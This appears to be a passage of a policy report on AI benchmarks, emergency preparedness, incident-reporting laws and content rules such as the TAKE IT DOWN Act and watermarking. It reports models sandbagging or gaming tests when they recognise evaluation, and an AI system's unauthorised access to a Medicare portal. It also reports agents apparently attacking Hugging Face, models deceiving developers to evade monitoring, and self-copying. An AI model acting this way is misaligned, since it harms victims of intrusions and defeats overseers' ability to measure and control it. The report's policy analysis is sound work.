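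A saturated test causes the opposite problem. Its results stop rising while models keep improving, so an official could easily conclude that progress has stopped. New tests also saturate quickly. If a test's hardest tasks are eight times as long as those today's models can manage, models will reach them after three doublings, which is 12 months at the four-month rate. An institute therefore has to start building the next test as soon as it begins using the current one.

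Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that this had become more common, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might hold back on a test where a high score would lead to restrictions. It might also get an inflated score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR has people review suspicious runs. Testers can check a result by comparing it with records of the model's real use, or by briefly training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises by more than the training should explain. Neither method is conclusive, so a low score should carry less weight than a high one.

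Secret results cause a different kind of false reassurance, because the public may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The US centre runs that risk by not publishing since June. Statistics offices have long dealt with a similar problem by collecting confidential returns from companies and publishing only totals. There are so few frontier developers that a total might reveal one company's figures, but an agency could still publish a range for the whole industry and say whether it had risen since the previous quarter.

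### Whether benchmark trends mislead policymakers

Naam, a technology writer, argues that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used the developers' own records to estimate how long a task their AI could complete with 80 percent reliability. He estimated about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmarks implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

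His explanation is that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can score. METR's own research supports this, since AI did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. If legislators think a one-week time horizon means that AI can replace an employee for a week, they could pass laws that don't fit the actual economy.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows a project may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which explains much of the gap. OpenAI's records also show rapid growth in the length of tasks its agents could complete at lower levels of reliability. The agents succeeded on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 percent of tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length the agents could manage at a given success rate more than doubled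 in seven months.

Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November the reported figure was around a working week, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

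How much the gap matters depends on the policy. A business that wants to hand work to an AI needs high reliability, so Naam's figures are a better guide for labour law than METR's. An attacker can tolerate many failures and immediately check whether an attack has worked. But retrying doesn't always help. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A cybersecurity agency should therefore ask how many tasks a model can complete at least once in a large number of attempts, which neither the 50 percent nor the 80 percent horizon shows.

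## Preparing for an AI emergency

Officials usually have weeks to decide what to do when a capability test result crosses a threshold, but they may have only hours when an AI system, or someone using one, is already causing serious harm. The response to such an emergency has seven stages: detecting the problem, reporting it, judging how severe it is, deciding who leads, containing the damage, restoring what broke and reviewing what happened. Each stage relies on things that must already be in place, such as logs, contact lists, legal powers and trained staff.

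Companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that even 99 percent reliable prevention is unlikely to contain everything. If 100 dangerous events begin over several years, and safeguards have an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

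### Detecting the incident

Investigators need records that link an action to a particular model and account, and someone has to monitor those records. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers monitor continuously for suspicious requests and that cloud companies watch for models copying themselves without permission. OpenAI has used request monitoring to stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns.

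AI developers were slow to discover what their systems had done in two of the best-known cases of 2026. On June 18 an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Its developer learned of this only in August, 44 to 74 days later. In the second case, Hugging Face was attacked from July 11 to 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

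In the Hugging Face case, the victim publicly disclosed the attack four days before the developer identified its own agents as responsible. A victim can detect a break-in but usually can't tell whose model is responsible. Governments could shorten this delay cheaply by requiring every large developer to keep a contact on duty who must search the company's logs when a victim supplies the times and network addresses of an attack. None of the three state frontier laws requires this.

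### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

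The fourth is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. The EU's Code of Practice covers a broader range of serious incidents and sets a different deadline for each kind.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | the four events above | nearly the same | nearly the same | disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
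| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable police or public safety agency | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general; urgent cases go to a suitable police or public safety agency | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
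| What the public learns | anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | yearly reports from 2028 | yearly reports from 2029 | nothing automatically |

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, according to the statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack, although a California State Assembly analysis described it as running from the incident itself. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay its own deadline. Illinois limits this by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer has learned enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers can still dispute when a belief became reasonable, but the company can't wait until it is certain.

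New York's reporting deadline is one of the clearest departures from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster says a report there must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A company can write that in an afternoon, so it has little excuse for missing the deadline. In an emergency, a short first report with details to follow is also better than a complete one two weeks later.

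The 24-hour notices, which cover the most urgent incidents, may go to a police force that has never dealt with a frontier model, while the state office that collects the other reports may not learn of the incident for days. A drafter could fix this by requiring that a copy go to the state office at the same time. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents in California and New York, but outsiders will seldom know whether an event meets the legal definition.

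### Two incidents against the deadlines

In the Medicare case, the government received notice on September 10, 84 days after the access. The developer learned of the access sometime in August, so the notice came 10 to 40 days later. The table shows when each notice would have been due if every duty had been in force and had applied. The Hugging Face deadlines run from July 20.

| Duty | Medicare notice due | Hugging Face notice due | Would the duty have applied? |
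|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | between August 16 and September 15 | August 4 | probably not to Medicare; open to dispute for Hugging Face |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | between August 4 and September 3 | July 23 | no, since neither law takes effect until January 2027 |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | between August 6 and September 5 | July 25 | possibly, if the model was on the European market and the breach counted as serious |
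| EU Code, 2 days for infrastructure | between August 3 and September 2 | July 22 | only if the event seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| California and Illinois, 24 hours | between August 2 and September 1 | July 21 | only with an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The September 10 notice would have missed the New York, Illinois and five-day EU deadlines no matter when in August the developer learned of the access. It would have met California's deadline only if the developer learned of the access on August 26 or later. Even then, a notice sent only to federal officials would not have satisfied California's SB 53, which requires a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

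But SB 53 probably did not require a report. Access to a portal is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to injury or catastrophic harm, or involves the kind of deception described in the fourth definition. The same is true of New York's and Illinois's laws, so even if this happened again in 2027, a developer would not have to tell either state. For Hugging Face, any argument that a report was required would depend on the fourth definition.

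The shorter deadlines would therefore have helped less than a broader definition. A legislature could extend the definition to any unauthorised access by a frontier model to a computer system outside the developer's control, except in trivial cases. This would have covered both incidents. It would produce many more reports, so the receiving office would need staff to sort them. No reporting deadline would have shortened the weeks between June 18 and the developer's discovery, because shortening that delay requires better monitoring.

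### Judging how severe it is

Early reports of an incident are usually incomplete, and officials without an agreed severity scale will argue about words like "serious" while the incident continues. Nuclear safety has for decades had a common scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which runs from 1 to 7 and lets a regulator in one country quickly understand a warning from another.

Security specialists score software flaws by severity, but AI has no equivalent yet. According to Bailey, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a proposal to score the risks of models in a similar way. Bailey wants each severity level to lead to a response chosen in advance.

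A model's capability score is not enough to judge an emergency, because a modest model connected to a hospital's systems can do more harm than a stronger one in a laboratory. The duty officer also needs to know whether the harm is still spreading, whether it is reversible, and how bad it could plausibly get before the next review. It is safer to set a high severity level early and lower it later, provided that a high level brings in more people and doesn't automatically shut anything down.

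### Deciding who leads

For its first few hours, an emergency caused by AI may look like an ordinary cyberattack, disease outbreak or power failure. The agency that normally handles such events will already be responding when someone discovers that AI is involved. Replacing that agency would be wasteful, since an AI agency knows little about treating patients or restoring a power grid.

CSET proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security lead preparations, because it has experience with emergencies and already coordinates the agencies responsible for each critical sector. CSET adds that the department and those agencies would need more AI expertise. The arrangement suits emergencies that spread from one sector to another, but it does not specify who would decide what happens to the AI model.

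By late 2026 the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence could all plausibly claim authority over that decision. Bailey argues that the government needs to settle who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and what right of appeal. A standing order could put the affected sector's agency in charge of the public response and name one official to deal with the developer. The government's AI testers would advise both. Chatham House recommends giving such testing institutes a formal role in crises because they already have agreements with the developers.

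### Containing the damage

A developer can suspend accounts that are causing harm or withdraw the whole model. Google did something similar in February 2024, for a much smaller problem, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. If the developer can't stop the model, a cloud company may be able to cut off the machines it runs on.

RAND's main work on this subject is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani and colleagues. It applies emergency planning to cases in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as a set of protocols for detection, escalation and containment, and take from it the idea that cloud companies should suspend the hardware that a spreading model needs. Suspending hardware works best when the model depends on a few large data centres.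 It is much less effective against a small model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can shut down every copy.

A company must also be able to carry out an order to contain a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June because it could not verify in real time which users were foreign nationals. Officials and developers should agree beforehand on which partial shutdowns are technically possible, how long each takes and who would lose service. They should also plan to preserve evidence, since a cloud company that wipes a machine to stop an attack may destroy the only record of how it began.

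Chatham House recommends building two kinds of control into AI systems. A circuit breaker interrupts a specific dangerous output, while a kill switch stops or pauses the whole system. A circuit breaker disrupts fewer innocent users but works only against dangers its designers anticipated.

### Emergency powers

A developer may refuse to shut down a profitable model, or a cloud company may fear that a customer will sue. The strongest argument for emergency powers is that a government will be too late if it has to pass a law first. Chatham House suggests powers that take effect under conditions set in advance and let officials demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and call on other countries for help. It would subject these powers to judicial limits and strict transparency.

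Opponents of a broad power over AI in "emergencies" cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over guardrails on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. The government used security powers to pressure a supplier in a disagreement over what its product should do, although there was no attack or accident to contain. A broad emergency power would give it a stronger means of doing so.

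The dispute also shows that withholding new powers doesn't prevent abuse, because the government used the powers it already had. In the Hugging Face case, the obstacle was identifying who was responsible, not acting quickly. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack had ended, and until then the government would have had no one to use an emergency power against. Developers may also cooperate without being compelled, as OpenAI did in June when it held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

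On balance, there is a good case for giving the government one narrow power to suspend named accounts, machines or model versions for up to 72 hours. A judge should have to approve any extension, and the official who signs the order should have to publish the reasons within a week. The statute should bar the government from using the power to obtain a model, change its guardrails or influence a contract. These limits would not restrain a government that ignores the courts. They would, however, have made the power useless in the Anthropic dispute, and the government could still use it to stop an attack in progress.

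### Recovery and review

Recovery plans need to cover both the systems that failed and the model that caused the failure. Hospitals and utilities need backups they have already tried restoring. The developer and the government also need to agree on what evidence would allow the model back into service, preferably before they withdraw it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing an emergency through a blameless postmortem, which looks for what went wrong without seeking to punish anyone. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if they won't be fired for it. But an attorney general may need the same facts to sue the company, and a company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers decide what engineers write down. American aviation law eases this conflict by keeping accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages, while the underlying facts stay available to the courts. The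 EU Code offers less protection, stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The review of the Hugging Face incident was fairly quick. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. The outside reports were valuable because they didn't depend only on OpenAI's account. A law could require such a review after every severe incident and set a deadline for publishing it.

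### Making separate plans fit together

Two companies' emergency plans can conflict even if each is sensible on its own. A cloud company might intend to delete a customer's machines as soon as it confirms an attack, while the AI developer's plan depends on examining them. Each might also expect the other to call the government. Mengesha calls this a coordination gap and thinks it will persist without outside help, because everyone benefits from a coordinated response but the companies that prepare for one bear most of the cost.

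The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but doesn't improve itself further.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
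3. A public authority compares the plans and identifies gaps and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people invested much less in avoiding a disaster when they didn't know where the danger threshold was. Not knowing what others would do made each person less willing to contribute. Companies with lawyers and repeated dealings may behave differently from people in a laboratory game, but the point about knowing one another's plans is convincing. Other fields already rely on it. For example, the International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of serious outbreaks.

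A company can file a plan and then ignore it if nobody enforces it. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and also suggests requiring companies to post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. The bond might push a company to follow its plan even when circumstances have made it a bad one, so the company should be able to depart from the plan if it records its reasons at the time. Because the plans would also interest attackers, Mengesha would make the scenarios public but share the responses only with the organisations involved.

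Nobody has tested the proposed registry. A government could start with the eight or so largest developers and their cloud suppliers, and see whether comparing their plans reveals enough conflicts to justify the work.

### China's four phases

China has a national emergency system that it is extending to AI. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents:

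1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The committee sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asks companies to monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards.

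This system spares AI companies and local officials from having to invent a structure. But the TC260 guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing measures mostly address content and ordinary security problems, with less on catastrophic risks. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic dangers and to keep a frontier safety policy, their term for what American laws call a frontier AI framework. Such policies would mainly serve the first two phases, so the proposal adds less to the response itself. Zhang and colleagues compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

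Zhang and colleagues cite a survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, although several Western signatories had not done so either.

China had an early test in the first months of 2026, when many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete important data. Central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and be ready to shut the agent down. The episode shows that China can warn and restrict quickly where the state is the employer, but not how it would cope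 with a model that was already causing widespread harm.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An American official who sees an AI-driven attack coming from Chinese machines may not know whether the Chinese government ordered it, a criminal launched it or a company lost control of a model. On September 25, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Another exchange was due by November. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

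To exchange warnings, the two governments need to know which incidents to report and who will answer, even if they do not agree on a name. Chatham House compares such arrangements to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can still fail when it is needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

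A useful channel between governments would have technical staff on both sides, because a diplomat may not be able to tell whether a description of a runaway model is credible. It would also have a short, agreed form for the first message and regular test calls. Neither side is likely to reveal how it detected an incident, so the form should ask only for what the other side needs in order to act, such as the time, the affected systems and whether the sender believes the harm is continuing. Each government would still have a reason to conceal an accident that embarrassed it.

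Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis makes them politically possible. Its example is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An equivalent draft for AI could cover notifying other countries and preserving evidence, and leave enforcement for later negotiation.

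### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary crisis in the roles they would have in a real one. CSET notes that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies, has run such exercises on AI. The first, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry. CISA used what it learned to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies should tell the government about AI security incidents and how the government would use the information. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary.

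RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put players in the roles of senior US officials facing cyberattacks of unclear origin. Their choices depended heavily on who or what was responsible, since retaliating against a state would make no sense if the cause was an AI that nobody controlled. Investing in attribution would therefore help in almost any response. Such an exercise can show what players want to know and where they disagree, but it can't establish how likely the scenario is or whether a shutdown would work.

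Emergency exercises in other fields go beyond discussion. In April 2026 WHO ran Polaris II, a multinational simulation of a disease outbreak that tested how information flowed and how countries mobilised staff across borders. An AI version could begin with an unannounced call at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to reach someone at each developer who has the authority to suspend a model. This could reveal a delay of, say, nine hours that a discussion would miss.

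### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference examined how ready 24 countries were on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. It gave each country a tier from S, the highest, to D on every indicator. It treated S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and published no ranking of countries. Three of the indicators bear directly on emergencies:

| Indicator | What a country needs for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
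|---|---|---|
| Incident response | an emergency plan that covers AI, a record of an exercise or a real response, and arrangements for coordination, recovery or review | 10 of 24 |
| Incident reporting | an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling a specific incident | 6 of 24 |
| Cross-border sharing and exercises | participation in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint warning | 7 of 24 |

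The study puts the incident-response figure at around 40 percent, and its average for the wider category implies ten countries. By comparison, 16 of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for monitoring risks. More governments are set up to notice a danger than to respond to one, which is worrying, though the Medicare case suggests that noticing is harder than the tiers imply.

The criteria give credit for evidence that arrangements exist but barely measure how well they work. A country could reach tier A for incident response with a plan, a coordination rule and a single poor exercise. A secretive government that prepares well would score badly, because the researchers counted missing public evidence as a "no". The sample also has 13 high-income countries and only three from the lower-middle and low-income groups, so its averages probably overstate how well prepared the world is.

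### A plan for one incident, hour by hour

Suppose a hospital group finds AI agents inside its scheduling systems in three American states in February 2027, and the disruption is delaying urgent operations. The agents use a commercial model that runs on two cloud services. The plan below is illustrative and assumes the government has the narrow suspension power described above.

| Hour | Who acts | What they do | What must already exist |
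|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital group | Calls the national cybersecurity agency and sends the times and network addresses of the intrusion | A number that someone answers at night |
| 1 | Cybersecurity agency | Sends these details to the duty contacts at every large developer and cloud company | A contact list that the agency tests every month |
| 3 | Developer | Matches the activity to its logs, suspends the accounts and saves the records | Searchable logs and a duty manager with authority to suspend |
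| 4 | Cybersecurity agency | Sets a provisional severity level and alerts the health department, which leads the public response | A severity scale and a standing order on who leads |
| 5 | Government AI institute | Advises on what the model can do and whether other hospitals are at risk | Staff who have already tested the model |
| 6 | Cloud companies | Stop any remaining agents and keep copies of the machines for investigators | An agreed shutdown procedure |
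| 8 | Health department | Tells the public which hospitals are affected, where to go for urgent care and what is still unknown | A draft statement and a list of alternative hospitals |
| 12 | Official handling the developer | Orders a suspension if a company has refused to act or can't be reached | The legal power and a judge on call |
| 18 | Foreign ministry | Warns other governments if the agents have reached systems abroad | Named contacts and an agreed first message |
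| 24 | Developer | Has notified a suitable public safety agency in each state that requires it, because patients are in danger | A short form and a list of recipients |
| 48 | Hospitals, developer and AI institute | Restore the most urgent systems first and test the fix before the accounts return | Working backups and conditions for restoring access |
| 72 | Developer and health department | The developer has reported to New York and Illinois if the event meets their definitions. The department ends the emergency or explains why it must continue, and appoints an independent review | Criteria for ending the emergency and a deadline for the review |

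If no developer recognises the activity by hour 6, the officials should assume the attacker is using a stolen or openly downloadable model. Suspending accounts would then achieve nothing, so they would concentrate on disconnecting hospital systems and blocking the attacker's machines.

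## What content rules try to do and how they have fared

Most content rules deal with harms that people already suffer, often one at a time, whereas an emergency plan prepares for a disaster that may never happen. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, recounts how classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools in October 2023 to turn the students' social media photos into fake explicit images. SB 53 and the other frontier laws would not have helped those students.

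Content rules work in several ways, and they put the duty on different people:

| Type of rule | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an output | the person who publishes it, or the company whose tool makes it | federal and Minnesota laws on fake intimate images |
| Removal on notice | the platform that hosts it | the 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Label or watermark | the AI developer, the user or the platform | the EU AI Act and China's labelling rules |
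| Companion chatbot rule | the company that runs the chatbot | California's SB 243 |
| Election deepfake law | whoever makes or shares the fake, or the platform | California's AB 2839 and AB 2655 |
| Political requirement | the developer | the 2025 US order on "woke AI" |

### Bans on fake intimate images

The main federal law is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It makes publishing a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult a crime if all of these conditions hold:

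- The person did not consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Courts must also order offenders to pay restitution. Sexual images of children were already illegal under older federal laws, which the Act leaves in place.

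The offence is narrow, and a jury doesn't have to decide whether a political message is misleading. It covers only publishing or threatening to publish an image, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it commits no crime under this Act. The fake must also be "indistinguishable" from a real image to a reasonable person. An abuser could argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label takes the image outside the definition, although the label does little to reduce the victim's humiliation.

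Minnesota went further and targeted the tools. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that the state's law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Police pursuing one publisher at a time could not keep up with that rate, which is about 190 images a minute.

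A ban on the tool can prevent the first copy from existing, but it makes the developer responsible for every failure of its filters. Suppose users make 10,000 attempts to undress someone in a photo, and the filter stops 99.9 percent of them. Ten images get through, and if each counts as a violation, the company could owe $5 million. A cautious company may withdraw the feature altogether, even for people with harmless uses such as editing holiday photos. xAI said in court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

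The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery. The bans apply from December 2, 2026, so there is no enforcement record yet. Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

### Removal within 48 hours

The second part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to platforms that mainly host what their users post:

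1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that its publication was nonconsensual.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.
3. If it doesn't, the person can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

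A cropped copy may not count as identical, so a victim may have to report it separately. The Act doesn't require platforms to use hashing, but Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that the FTC's chairman asked them to consider it. Hashing gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can catch it if it reappears.

There is good evidence that a legal duty gets images removed. Before the Act, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations. Federal law gives platforms a strong reason to remove these, and X took all 25 down within 25 hours. They reported the other half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity, and X had removed none of them after three weeks. The study covered only one platform and a small number of images.

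The same incentive can lead platforms to remove lawful posts. The Act protects a platform from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform. Removing it without checking makes financial sense whenever

chance that the request is valid × chance of a fine × $53,088 > $1.

If a platform that wrongly keeps an image has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined, it has a financial incentive to remove any post when the removal request has more than a 1.9 percent chance of being valid. Having to pay someone to check requests strengthens that incentive.

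Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", which is a prediction about how people will use it. Nobody has yet published a measurement of wrongful removals under the Act. The nearest evidence comes from copyright. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2 percent, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and in 28.4 percent there was some other reason to doubt the request's validity. Most of those requests came from companies using automated systems, so requests from individual victims may be more accurate. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks two safeguards found in copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material object and have it restored, and penalises knowingly false requests.

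Congress could add both protections without slowing removal. The platform would still take the image down within 48 hours, then notify the person who posted it and consider any objection. An explicit image should stay down during the dispute, because a wrongful removal is usually easier to reverse than the spread of a real victim's image.

The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC opened a complaints website that day, and its chairman had written to 15 companies the week before (FTC, 2026). The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the agency then sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms. No FTC case against a platform appears to have become public by early December.

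### Labels and watermarks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the result is artificial. If the work is obviously artistic or satirical, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. These duties began to apply in August 2026, but developers got some extra time to mark the outputs of systems already on the market.

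Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a label that users can see or hear and one in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content). Platforms must check for these labels and tell users whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A user who accepts responsibility for labelling an item can ask the developer for a version without the visible label, but the developer must keep a record for at least six months. The platform checks may catch content that the developer or user left unlabelled, but the developer's records could help the state trace a speaker.

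Labels do affect what people believe, though often in unhelpful ways, such as making readers trust accurate news less. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in two experiments. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect.

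Labels may also fail to make an argument less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), many people who watched a fake video confession still relied on it when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was a deepfake.

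Partial labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more believable. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines. People believed those headlines less but were slightly more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. If most AI images carry a label, people may similarly assume that an unlabelled image is real. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the opposite problem, the "liar's dividend", in which public worry about fakes makes it easier for someone to dismiss an authentic recording.

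Most of these studies surveyed people online minutes after they saw a label, so they provide less evidence about the effects of seeing labels in a real feed for months.

A label also has to reach the viewer. Taking a screenshot usually removes metadata, so developers also hide watermarks in the pixels. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked such watermarks by adding noise to an image and having an AI model reconstruct it. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the watermarks made by one of the sturdier methods, while conventional attacks removed at most 3 percent. Newer watermarks may survive such attacks better, but the models used to remove them will also improve.

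Platforms can lose provenance information even when nobody tries to remove it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a standard provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the video's description.

The losses at each stage compound. Suppose 80 percent of fakes come from tools that add a watermark, half of those watermarks survive editing and uploading, and platforms show a label for half of the survivors. Then only 20 percent of fakes reach viewers with a label (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The criminals legislators worry about most can choose an open model that adds no watermark, so their fakes are likely to be among the other 80 percent. Labelling is more useful for people with no reason to hide their use of AI, such as advertisers and newsrooms, and for platforms that want to filter spam.

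### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend or partner. Families have sued, alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, sometimes by discouraging the teenagers from seeking help. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that clinical addiction is hard to distinguish from heavy use, and that many things besides a chatbot affect a young person's mental health. Some people find these products supportive, so a ban could also cause harm.

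Legislators have mostly chosen reminders and crisis procedures instead of bans. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users they know are minors. At least every three hours, they must remind those users to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law on reminders and suicide.

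China's rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human takeover when a user explicitly threatened suicide. It also barred content that endangered national security, so it would restrict political discussion as well as protect vulnerable users such as lonely teenagers.

It's too early to know whether any of this reduces harm. From July 2027, California operators must report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. A high number could mean that the procedure works well or that the chatbot attracts many people in distress, so researchers would also need to compare similar users with and without the safeguards.

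### Election deepfakes in court

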